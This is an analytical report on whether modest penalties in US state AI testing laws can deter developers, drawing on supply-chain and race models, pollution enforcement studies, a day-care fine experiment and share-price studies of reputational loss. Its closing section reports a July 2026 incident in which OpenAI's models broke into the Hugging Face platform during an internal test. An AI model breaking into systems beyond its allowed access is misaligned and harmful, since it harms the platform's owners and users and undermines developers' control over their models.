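*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model of a supply chain to show how some regulation can make products less safe than no regulation. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Revenue rises with the final level of safety. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

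In the simplest example, the final safety level without regulation is 0.5. If the companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. If the developer then invests nothing, the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a very small profit. The product's safety falls to 0.49 and revenue falls by only 2%, but the developer saves the whole cost of its safety work, so its profit rises by about 30%.

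This effect is impossible if the required minimum is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation. Regulating both companies also helps. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than it did without regulation. Both would have preferred this outcome from the start, but neither could trust the other to invest enough.

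Laufer and colleagues' model covers weak standards but not weak penalties, because it assumes penalties so strict that a company either meets the standard or leaves the market. If a company can pay $1 million and ignore the standard, it will behave roughly as though there were no standard, and safety will stay near its unregulated level rather than fall below it. A small penalty could still do harm if customers wrongly assumed that the law had made developers run their tests and stopped checking for themselves, but the model doesn't include this possibility.

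The backfiring result depends on regulating only the specialist, but the state testing laws also regulate the general-purpose developer. In the paper's numerical example, regulating only the general-purpose developer made products slightly safer. The model also has no competing general-purpose developers, so it is poor evidence about whether small fines can restrain a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses another supply-chain model and is also poor evidence on this question, because it assumes that fines are large enough for perfect enforcement.

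### The case for a common rule

The best argument for modest penalties is that they apply to every large developer. A careful company loses customers when its rivals are careless, but not when everyone has to run the same tests. If developers would rather be careful and are only afraid of falling behind, modest penalties may be enough to make them comply.

In Gan's model, a common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe much more than one developer's restraint does. Three racing developers each put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from a scenario. If one developer cuts its share to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three make the same cut, the risk falls to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that the common rule does.

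But the rule in this example limits how fast developers may go, which none of the testing laws does. Gan also tries requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%. The developers respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the common rule, so it is not evidence that a $1 million fine could enforce it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that two competing companies may hold back even without a law. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is high enough, they hold back, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. In between, either outcome is stable, because each company does what it expects the other to do. In that range, a law might change the outcome mainly by changing what the companies expect of each other.

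### An example with two developers

In this model, developers A and B can each run a required test or skip it. If only one skips, it takes $96 million of business from the other. Each skipped test also costs each company $10 million, because an accident would damage the whole industry. The "ordinary race" column of the table gives the results.

The last column adds a cost for being the only company to skip testing. That company loses another $90 million, perhaps because employees leave and its insurer charges more. If both companies skip testing, neither pays this cost.

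| What they do | Ordinary race | Race with a cost of standing out |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | A: $0; B: $0 | A: $0; B: $0 |
| Only A skips | A: +$86 million; B: −$106 million | A: −$4 million; B: −$106 million |
| Only B skips | A: −$106 million; B: +$86 million | A: −$106 million; B: −$4 million |
| Both skip | A: −$20 million; B: −$20 million | A: −$20 million; B: −$20 million |

In the ordinary race, A does $86 million better by skipping testing, whether or not B tests. If B skips, for example, A loses $20 million by skipping and $106 million by testing. The same is true of B, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested. An expected sanction changes this only if it exceeds $86 million, in which case both test. If the chance of being fined is 25%, the fine must be more than $344 million.

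When standing out makes a developer worse off, A prefers to test if B tests, but still prefers to skip if B skips. The outcome where both test is now stable without any fine, as is the outcome where both skip. A's choice depends on how confident it is that B will test. The next table shows how an expected sanction changes the confidence A needs to choose testing.

| Expected sanction | Ordinary race | Confidence needed to test, with a cost of standing out |
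|---|---|---|
| $0 | Both skip | 96% |
| $1 million | Both skip | 94% |
| $10 million | Both skip | 84% |
| $50 million | Both skip | 40% |
| More than $86 million | Both test | None |

A small sanction can therefore be enough if developers already trust each other almost completely. It can also protect an arrangement that is working. If the value of an early release rose from $96 million to $101 million, a company would gain $1 million by being the only one to skip testing, and an expected sanction of just over $1 million would cancel that gain. New York's maximum penalty of $3 million for later violations could cancel it if the chance of a full penalty were above one third.

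But a small sanction does very little to persuade developers that distrust each other to test. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will test, an expected sanction of $1 million won't persuade A to test, but a reliable audit that raised A's estimate to 97% would, even without a fine. The Illinois audits might therefore do more good by reassuring rivals than by leading to penalties, provided that the published reports aren't too heavily redacted and the frameworks contain commitments worth auditing.

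### What developers say and support

Leading developers' safety policies address the risk of less careful rivals. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

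In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. The company aims to follow the stricter measures when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

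These policies look like those of companies that want to be careful if others are, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could write the same words. The clauses also matter under SB 53, because a developer that properly uses an exception allowing weaker safeguards after a rival's release has broken no promise. OpenAI has published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

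Both companies also supported the Illinois Act. An OpenAI representative told a state senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting "aligned frameworks" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the audits would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Three other trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill because there were no certified auditors or settled auditing methods.

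NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this objection weak because everyone has until 2028 to prepare and the audits check only compliance. This answers the complaint about timing better than the one about judgment, since an auditor checking a promise to give test results "appropriate" weight would still have to decide what is appropriate.

As the common-rule argument predicts, OpenAI and Anthropic support the Act. In the ordinary race above, a sanction large enough to make both developers test leaves each $20 million better off, and neither has to pay it. But they also have little reason to oppose a sanction too small to change anything. Both already publish frameworks, so the new duties cost them little, and they may prefer similar laws in three states to a different law in every state.

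A company's support for penalties that could seriously hurt it would be better evidence that it wants a common rule for all developers. Anthropic's proposal for fines that rise with revenue and a federal power to block models fits that explanation better, as does OpenAI's later request to strengthen SB 53. Even so, a company can safely propose a strict law if it doubts that legislators will pass it.

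### Rivals beyond a regulator's reach

A penalty is much less effective if it applies to only one developer. In the ordinary race, if A faces an expected sanction of $100 million and B faces none, A tests and B skips testing. A loses $106 million and B gains $86 million. Raising A's fine has no effect on B. The public still gets some benefit because one company has tested its model, but A now has a strong reason to lobby against the law or move the work elsewhere.

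B could be a foreign company with no offices or assets in the United States. A state law might apply to it, but the attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty. B could also be an American developer with less than $500 million in revenue, in which case the million-dollar penalties wouldn't cover it. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

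How much this matters depends on how close the rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to complete safety, so a team with a larger lead can be more careful. Similarly, an American developer that is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival can take two weeks to run a test and keep most of its lead, but one that is two weeks ahead would lose all of it.

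## Field studies of penalties on companies

Most of what researchers know about how companies respond to penalties comes from pollution control. Factories regularly report what they discharge, and regulators record their inspections and fines, so researchers can check whether companies pollute less after a fine. They cannot yet do this for AI testing laws, which are too new.

### Two reviews of corporate deterrence

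In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues found 265 eligible studies of legal measures meant to stop companies from breaking the law. Nearly half of the usable results concerned environmental offences. They averaged the results separately for new or changed laws, for punitive sanctions such as fines, and for regulatory policy, which includes inspections and the regulator's resources.

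The table gives average results for studies that compared companies with one another. Some of these studies reported the difference between two groups of companies in standard deviations, a measure of how much companies vary. Others reported a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Results averaged | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
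|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed laws | 5 | Difference of 0.02 | Borderline |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference of 0.20 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Difference of 0.87 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | No |
| Several measures together | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | Yes |

These results are weak support for fines, but they aren't good evidence that fines fail. The margin of error on the 0.20 figure runs from −1.10 to 1.50, so the five results are as compatible with a large deterrent effect as with a large increase in offending. The results for regulatory policy contradict each other. The correlation of 0.11 for combined measures is statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies.

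Studies like these can easily understate deterrence. Regulators tend to inspect and fine the worst companies most, so a simple comparison can make it look as if inspections cause violations. But other errors exaggerate deterrence. Simpson and colleagues found stronger effects in studies with weaker designs and in studies that used people's reports of their own conduct instead of official records.

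Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, reached similar conclusions from 80 results in 58 studies. Combined measures consistently reduced offending. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. The reviewers recommend consistent inspections with some education and cooperation, and combining measures for the largest effect. But a study of combined measures can't show which of them worked. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, calls the review diligent but says the available studies are limited for most of its tests.

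### A fine on one paper mill

A fine may deter companies other than the one that pays it. Most earlier research on pollution enforcement missed this because it looked only at the punished plant. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied records from 1988 to 1996 for 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Each mill's permit limited its discharges of two common water pollutants, and the mill had to report its discharges of each every month.

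Regulators imposed only 24 fines for breaking these limits, or about one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000, so a violation cost a mill about $2,700 in fines on average. Yet in the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in the state. The reduction was still about 27% in the second year. The mill that paid the fine improved only slightly more than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

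Shimshack and Ward explain this by suggesting that mills don't know how strict their regulator is, and learn by watching what happens to their neighbours. This also fits their finding that whether the regulator fined anyone at all mattered much more than the size of the fine. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by about 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%.

Formal warnings and orders without fines had no detectable effect. Inspections reduced violations, but one more inspection reduced them much less than one more fine. Shimshack and Ward had to account for inspectors visiting mills they already suspected. They did this partly by using changes in how often the state inspected its other mills. Without this correction, inspections appeared to be associated with more violations.

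The main weakness is that the result depends on just 24 fines, from eight of the 23 regulators. A regulator that starts fining mills may also become stricter in other ways, in which case some of the apparent effect of the fine would come from those changes. A state may also fine a mill after an unusually bad period, when violations would have fallen anyway. This is less of a worry, because unexplained runs of violations died out within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

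The mills also reported their own violations, so fines could have led them to lie. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this when they compared reports from months with and without an inspector present. Employees who falsified a report risked prison, which gave them a strong reason to be honest.

*When and why do plants comply?* (2005) examined air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills and found that plants owned by larger companies responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. This is some reason to doubt that audits alone would do much to change a very large developer's conduct.

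### Penalties that rise for repeat offenders

Many US agencies, including the regulators of workplace safety, medicines and financial markets, treat repeat offenders more harshly, according to Shimshack and Ward (2019). Under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a high priority violator. The plant then faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing its problems, and keeps this status until it has fixed them all.

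*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) describes a Texas oil refinery that was placed under heightened scrutiny in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine because of this status. The refinery eventually made two investments in controlling and monitoring pollution, and it returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

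Blundell and colleagues estimated the effect of this system using 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. From the plants' behavior, they estimated how strongly plants wanted to avoid investments, fines and priority status. They then simulated a system that treats all violators alike. With the same total fines, damage from pollution would be 164% higher. To keep the damage at its actual level, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines.

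Escalation works in this model because a plant can avoid the high penalties by investing. If a regulator fines every violator the same amount, it penalizes plants that haven't yet had time to fix the problem and has less left to threaten them with if they don't. But doubling fines for high priority violators, who already face the highest penalties, would increase total fines by 13% and reduce pollution damage by only 3.3%.

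These figures come from simulations, so they are less reliable than a comparison of plants under two real systems would be. Blundell and colleagues lacked detailed pollution data for most of their records. They had to infer many investments from how regulators responded, and to assume that plants correctly judged their chances of inspection and punishment.

The maximum penalties in New York and Illinois also escalate, but only once, from $1 million to $3 million. Neither law automatically requires closer inspection after a first violation or lets the developer return to the lower maximum by improving its testing. The additional $2 million is also only about 2% of the $96 million that the developer in the earlier example gains by releasing a week earlier. Escalation would deter that developer much better if a second violation could delay its next model.

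### Higher maximums and profitable violations

In 1991 the EPA raised its fines for breaking hazardous waste rules to 10 or 20 times their previous level, and compliance improved, according to Resources' *Where Things Stand with Hazardous Waste Regulation*. Stafford's *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (2002) compared violations before and after the increase. According to Shimshack and Ward, the study found that violations fell, but it had no data on the inspections and fines that companies faced. It therefore can't show how much of the fall came from stricter enforcement or other changes at the same time.

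The same increase would raise California's maximum to $10 million or $20 million. A $20 million penalty could deter a developer that gains $14 million by releasing a week early, but only if the chance of the full penalty were above 70%. Higher penalties may also do little to prevent accidental violations. Resources gives the example of a leaking storage tank. An AI developer could forget to repeat a test after changing a model, and an audit might prevent this better than a larger fine.

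A high maximum penalty also has little effect if regulators don't use it. *Profiting from Pollution* (Atkinson, 2023) examined civil court cases that the EPA brought against factories, power plants and other fixed sources under the Clean Air Act. In 36% of them, the company still profited from the violation after paying the penalty, and almost every large violation was profitable. Total penalties would have had to be about five times larger to remove the gains. In every profitable case, the law allowed a larger penalty and the EPA's own policy called for one.

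One of these cases involved a copper smelter in Arizona, owned by the mining company ASARCO, that had been breaking an emissions standard since 2005. In 2015 the company agreed to spend about $150 million on complying and $9 million on local projects. It also agreed to pay a $4.5 million penalty, when the maximum was about $139 million. Atkinson estimates that ASARCO had gained $32.6 million by delaying the work between 2011 and 2015, which left it $19.1 million better off after the penalty and the local projects.

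Atkinson's method is conservative in one respect, because it uses dates that make most violations look shorter than they were. But the study covers only cases the EPA took to court, and it calculates what companies gained without testing whether a larger penalty would have stopped them.

Fines of $48,000 greatly reduced violations at paper mills, while penalties averaging $1.1 million left many other polluters with a profit, probably because the mills' violations cost less to avoid. A mill can often stay within its monthly limit by maintaining its equipment or being more careful, but the companies in Atkinson's cases needed $37.5 million of work on average. An AI developer that fails to publish a document is in a similar position to the mills. Skipping a test that delays a release is more like the violations in Atkinson's cases, because the developer gains by earning money sooner, much as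 ASARCO gained by spending it later.

### The day-care experiment

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that a fine can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay behind. Six centres introduced a fine and four did not, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the paper. The fine was about $3 for arriving more than ten minutes late. The researchers recorded lateness for four weeks before the fine and for the twelve weeks it lasted.

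Lateness almost doubled at the centres that introduced the fine, and it didn't fall when they dropped it. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt they were paying for a service. Another is that parents who had worried about what the centre might do if they were often late now knew that it would charge them $3.

Later studies suggest that this result depends heavily on the circumstances. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, examined the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and explained that the fine was a response to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a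 last resort. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and it is unclear from the study which feature of the scheme mattered most.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced people's expected lateness and didn't change their moral view of it in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. But people may be less punctual in practice than they say they would be in a survey.

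The Haifa result may have a parallel in AI. Before SB 53, a developer's safety framework was a voluntary promise, and some employees probably felt a moral duty to keep it. Now a lawyer can tell them that breaking it costs at most $1 million per violation. If the managers who decide on a release had feared something much worse, learning this could make them more willing to skip a test.

Even so, the day-care parents in Haifa are weak evidence about corporations. A late parent has to face the teacher, while a company's finance and legal departments compare costs as part of their job, so a fine has less guilt to replace. A company may also face lawsuits, court orders and bad publicity on top of the penalty, and the parents faced nothing comparable. The pollution studies are better evidence because they cover companies, and they mostly find that fines reduce violations. However, they don't rule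 out that fines could increase violations in AI, as they did at the day-care centers. The mills already faced possible fines when the studies began, so none of the studies shows what happens when a law first introduces a fine for breaking a voluntary promise.

### How far the findings apply to AI testing

The paper mills worked under very different conditions from AI developers.

| | Paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study | Large developers under the state testing laws |
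|---|---|---|
| Number | 217 | A handful |
| Typical breach | Discharging more than a numerical limit | Failing to follow one's own framework |
| Outside checks | About 1.1 inspections per mill each year | No official power to test models; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Punishment for false reports | Large criminal penalties, including prison | Civil penalty of up to $1 million or $3 million |
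| Size of fines | $48,000 on average | At most $1 million or $3 million per violation |

Companies learn from each other's fines, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers. Every large developer would study the first penalty under SB 53, whereas a paper mill might not hear about a fine on the other side of the state. Developers would learn from that penalty whether the attorney general is willing to sue and how a court counts violations. An attorney general who can afford only one case could therefore influence the whole industry.

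But developers might also learn that they had been too worried. Suppose a court treats a year of skipped tests as a single violation and fines the developer $1 million. Developers would take more care to publish documents on time, knowing that the state enforces the law, but they would also know that an early release worth $96 million is far more profitable than they had feared. The mills' fines probably didn't have this drawback, because the violations were much cheaper to avoid.

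The finding that warnings do little without fines probably applies to AI developers too. This is another reason to be wary of the penalty-free right to cure that trade groups wanted in SB 53.

The 64% reduction should not be applied to AI. An inspector can measure a mill's discharge, but the quality of a safety test is a matter of judgment. The pollution evidence is therefore most relevant to duties that are easy to check, such as reporting an incident on time. A developer could respond to a fine by documenting its poor tests more thoroughly instead of improving them, and an auditor might not notice.

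Differences in inspections also make it harder to apply the pollution studies to AI laws. Regulators had to inspect each large mill at least once a year, and in the longest inspections, which took about 30 days, inspectors collected their own samples. Illinois audits will be as frequent but will check only compliance. The European Commission's evaluations could be more like the mill inspections, and its maximum fines are much larger than any in the pollution studies. The EU has imposed large fines on technology companies under its data-protection and platform laws, but the amounts alone don't show whether the companies changed their conduct.

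The main limit on this evidence may be the cost of complying. Blundell and colleagues estimate that for about 96% of plants, an investment in controlling pollution was as costly as $218,000 to $450,000 in fines. The $200,000 cost of preparing a required document is close to this range, so it is reasonable to expect that state penalties can make developers publish documents if the state enforces the law. Delaying a release by a week costs $96 million, more than 200 times the top of the range. Atkinson's cases are the closest match in these studies, and in the largest of them companies nearly always profited from breaking the law.

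## Stock-market and publicity studies of reputational loss

A developer that skips a promised test may lose more from bad publicity than from the fine. Business customers might cancel contracts, engineers might refuse job offers, and investors might pay less for its shares. Financial economists define this reputational loss as the fall in a company's value, beyond its fines, legal costs and damages, that occurs because others deal with it on worse terms. If the loss is large and companies expect it, a $1 million penalty could deter them much more than the fine alone would.

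### How an event study works

Researchers usually estimate reputational losses with an event study, which examines how a company's share price moves when the public learns of misconduct. Prices also move for other reasons, so researchers first work out how the shares normally follow the market. The abnormal return is the part of the day's movement that this doesn't explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

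R is the day's return on the company's shares, and M is the day's return on the whole market. α is the shares' usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the shares follow the market.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with an α of 0 and a β of 1.2. News of misconduct breaks on a day when the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4%. The expected fall, given the market's, is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%, or −$2.8 billion. If investors expect $500 million in fines and $300 million in damages, and also learn that the company's accounts had inflated its value by $400 million, these account for $1.2 billion of the $2.8 billion. The remaining $1.6 billion is the estimated reputational loss.

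This remainder also includes anything the researchers did not subtract. If the public discovers that an AI developer has been skipping tests, investors may expect it to start running them and therefore release its models later. Its shares could then fall even if no customer, employee or lender cared about the breach.

### Accounting fraud and financial misconduct

The largest estimates come from studies of accounting fraud. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misrepresenting their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

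About a quarter of shareholders' losses was a correction, because the false accounts had made the companies look more valuable than they were. Fines and class-action settlements explained another 9%. The remaining two-thirds was reputational loss, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

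The market value lost from correcting the accounts is the hardest part to estimate. Karpoff and colleagues took each company's largest write-off and multiplied it by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. When they made that ratio 50% larger, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. A bigger difficulty is that news of a fraud came out in stages, over more than four years on average, so they had to add up the abnormal returns on several dates. Leaks or unrelated news could have distorted the total.

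Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, largely avoided this problem by studying Britain, where regulators normally announced a case only once, after they had decided the penalty. Investors also hardly ever sued, so there were few future damages to estimate. The study covers 40 cases from 2001 to 2011, mostly involving financial companies, and excludes cases where the news had leaked. The table gives the averages as percentages of the companies' market value.

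| Cases | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| Harm to customers or investors (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Harm to others (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | None | None detected |

The average reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 40 cases. When Armour and colleagues added 40 cases with leaks or other complications, the average share-price fall shrank from 1.68% to 0.92%, and it remained significant in only one of their two statistical tests.

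Multiplying an AI penalty by nine also wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the reputational loss, because Armour and colleagues found that larger penalties didn't go with larger losses. A small fine can accompany a large loss, or none. Even if the loss were nine times the penalty, a $1 million penalty would cost a developer $10 million in total, far less than the $96 million it gains in the earlier example by releasing a model a week early.

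### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Who had been harmed mattered much more in the British cases. The 26 cases of harm to customers or investors included selling people unsuitable mortgage products and telling shareholders important news too late. The other 14 included weak controls against money laundering and failures to report trades. Share prices didn't fall in those 14 cases, even though the fines were larger relative to the companies' value.

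This makes sense if people punish companies mainly to protect themselves. Customers who learn that a bank has sold others a bad product have good reason to leave. If they learn instead that it failed to check for money laundering, they may disapprove, but they have lost nothing and can expect the same service as before.

Pollution also mostly harms people who don't do business with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that share prices fell when companies broke environmental laws, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. Fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value in the 148 cases with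 penalty data, while its shares fell by only 0.62%. When cases that first became public at settlement were left out, about a fifth of the fall was reputational, but this was too small to distinguish from zero.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an earlier analysis and again found no significant reputational loss. They found none in more recent data either, so growing public interest in the environment doesn't seem to have changed the pattern. Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021), in *Shareholders and the environment*, reviewed more than 100 event studies of environmental news. Harmful events lowered share prices by about 2% on average, but the median fall was 0.6%, and the reviewers consider this far too little to discipline companies.

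Their main example is the mining company Vale, whose dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed more than 250 people. Vale had already been involved in a similar disaster, and any damage that did to its reputation didn't prevent this one.

Armour and colleagues conclude in a VoxEU article that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers and investors. Their argument is good, because if nobody else punishes a company for harming outsiders, nearly all the deterrence has to come from the state's penalty.

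### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Event studies measure what a company loses after its violation becomes public. They don't show whether other companies behave better to avoid the same loss, and every company in the accounting study had committed its violation despite that risk. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) tested deterrence more directly.

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, adopted a common policy on press releases. If an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA would send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, except that only the first gets a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened near workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. OSHA did not disclose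 the cutoff, so employers had no obvious way to keep their penalties just below it.

After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The working-paper version, Johnson (2017), reports 1.7 fewer violations and also fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents. OSHA would have needed another 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The working paper gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends a lot on the method, but either figure is large given how little a press release costs.

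Employers may have feared bad publicity, or they may have learned that OSHA was active nearby, as the paper mills in the previous section seem to have learned about their regulator. But the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. This suggests that employers worried about what their workers would do with the information, since fear of inspectors alone would not easily explain why unions made such a difference. However, areas with strong unions may also differ in other ways.

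The study fits the pattern in the share-price evidence, because an unsafe workplace harms the employer's own workers, who can demand changes, ask for more money or leave. The neighbours of a polluting factory usually have no similar way to put pressure on it.

### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on 12 July 2019, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved a $5 billion settlement with the company. The rise is weak evidence that investors don't care about very large penalties, because Facebook had told them in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, and they had already taken most of it into account. The settlement also removed the risk of something worse.

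The result is very different when measured from an earlier date. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's shares fell by about 7% on the next trading day, reducing its market value by roughly $36 billion, or seven times the later fine. The share price recovered by mid-May, after the company reported strong earnings.

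Despite the recovery, Facebook may have suffered some reputational loss, since its shares might have risen further without the scandal. But any lasting loss was evidently small compared with the growth of its business. Users, whose privacy had suffered, had few similar networks to move to. Advertisers, who provided almost all of Facebook's revenue, had lost nothing and could still reach those users.

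### Who would punish an AI developer

The state testing laws address catastrophic risks, and most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the developer. A company that pays for a coding assistant has little to fear from a skipped biological weapons test compared with the public. The share-price studies therefore suggest that such a breach would do little harm to the developer's reputation if no disaster followed.

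Customers might still take the skipped test as a sign that the developer is careless in general. If it didn't test for weapons, perhaps it also didn't check whether its agents delete customers' files or leak their data. The accounting study gives this some support, because reputation made up a larger share of the loss at companies that spent money on research or had many intangible assets, and AI developers fit both descriptions. But investors in Britain didn't seem to conclude that banks with weak controls against money laundering might be careless elsewhere too.

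Business customers can punish a developer by switching to a rival more easily than Facebook's users could, because several companies sell similar models and many customers already use more than one. They will do so only if they think the rival is safer, and they may not know whether it ran its own tests.

Like the workers in Johnson's study, AI researchers have bargaining power. Their skills are scarce enough that they have it even without a union, and a developer that lost a few important teams could fall behind its competitors. But those workers were protecting their own safety, while a researcher who objects to a skipped test is mostly protecting other people, and may own shares that rise in value if the model comes out early.

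Liability insurers have a better reason than customers to care about harm to strangers, because they pay when strangers win damages. An insurer could raise a developer's premium after learning that the developer had skipped a test. But this pressure is only as strong as the threat of lawsuits, and an insurer would not pay for harm beyond the policy's limit.

Investors would probably react more strongly if the developer had lied about the test. Under SB 53, a developer that skips a test can only leave the result out of its transparency report or make a false statement. A false statement could mislead customers and shareholders as well as the public, so it is much closer to the misconduct that investors punish heavily. Small fines may therefore deter more when a law also requires companies to disclose publicly what they have done.

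Armour and colleagues' estimates suggest that a company ten times larger loses about one percentage point less of its value, though this result disappeared in some versions of their analysis. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion would lose only 1% of its value, or $5 billion, if the public discovered the lie. The developer would then lose money on average from a breach worth $96 million if the chance of discovery were above 2%. But if investors saw the breach only as a risk to strangers, the reputational loss might be zero, leaving only the state's penalty to deter the developer.

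A journalist or employee could also make a breach public without a lawsuit, so the chance of a reputational loss could be higher than the chance of a fine.

### What share prices can reveal about AI developers

Event studies need a share price, and some of the most important developers haven't had one. A private company's value becomes visible only when it raises money or lets employees sell shares. Those sales may be months apart, and a lot of other news comes out in between. Alphabet and Meta are listed, but they make most of their money from advertising, so even a serious AI scandal might barely move their shares.

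Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 makes better evidence possible, because daily trading would let researchers see how investors react to news about a company whose business is almost entirely AI. Armour and colleagues used 260 days of earlier prices to estimate how each company's shares normally moved, so researchers would need about a year of trading to get an equally good baseline for Anthropic. They could use a shorter period, but a newly listed company's shares may move a lot for reasons unrelated to the news.

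Listing on a stock exchange also changes a developer's incentives. Buyers of listed shares depend much more on public statements than investors in a private developer, who can question the company before they put in money. A false claim about safety testing could mislead many of these buyers and lead to lawsuits. But public shareholders may press the company to release models sooner.

### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

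The best recent chance to see how customers react came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Early reactions were alarmed. An executive at Presidio, a large technology reseller, called the incident "extremely scary" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). But a reseller can be frightened by a supplier's mistake and still sell its products.

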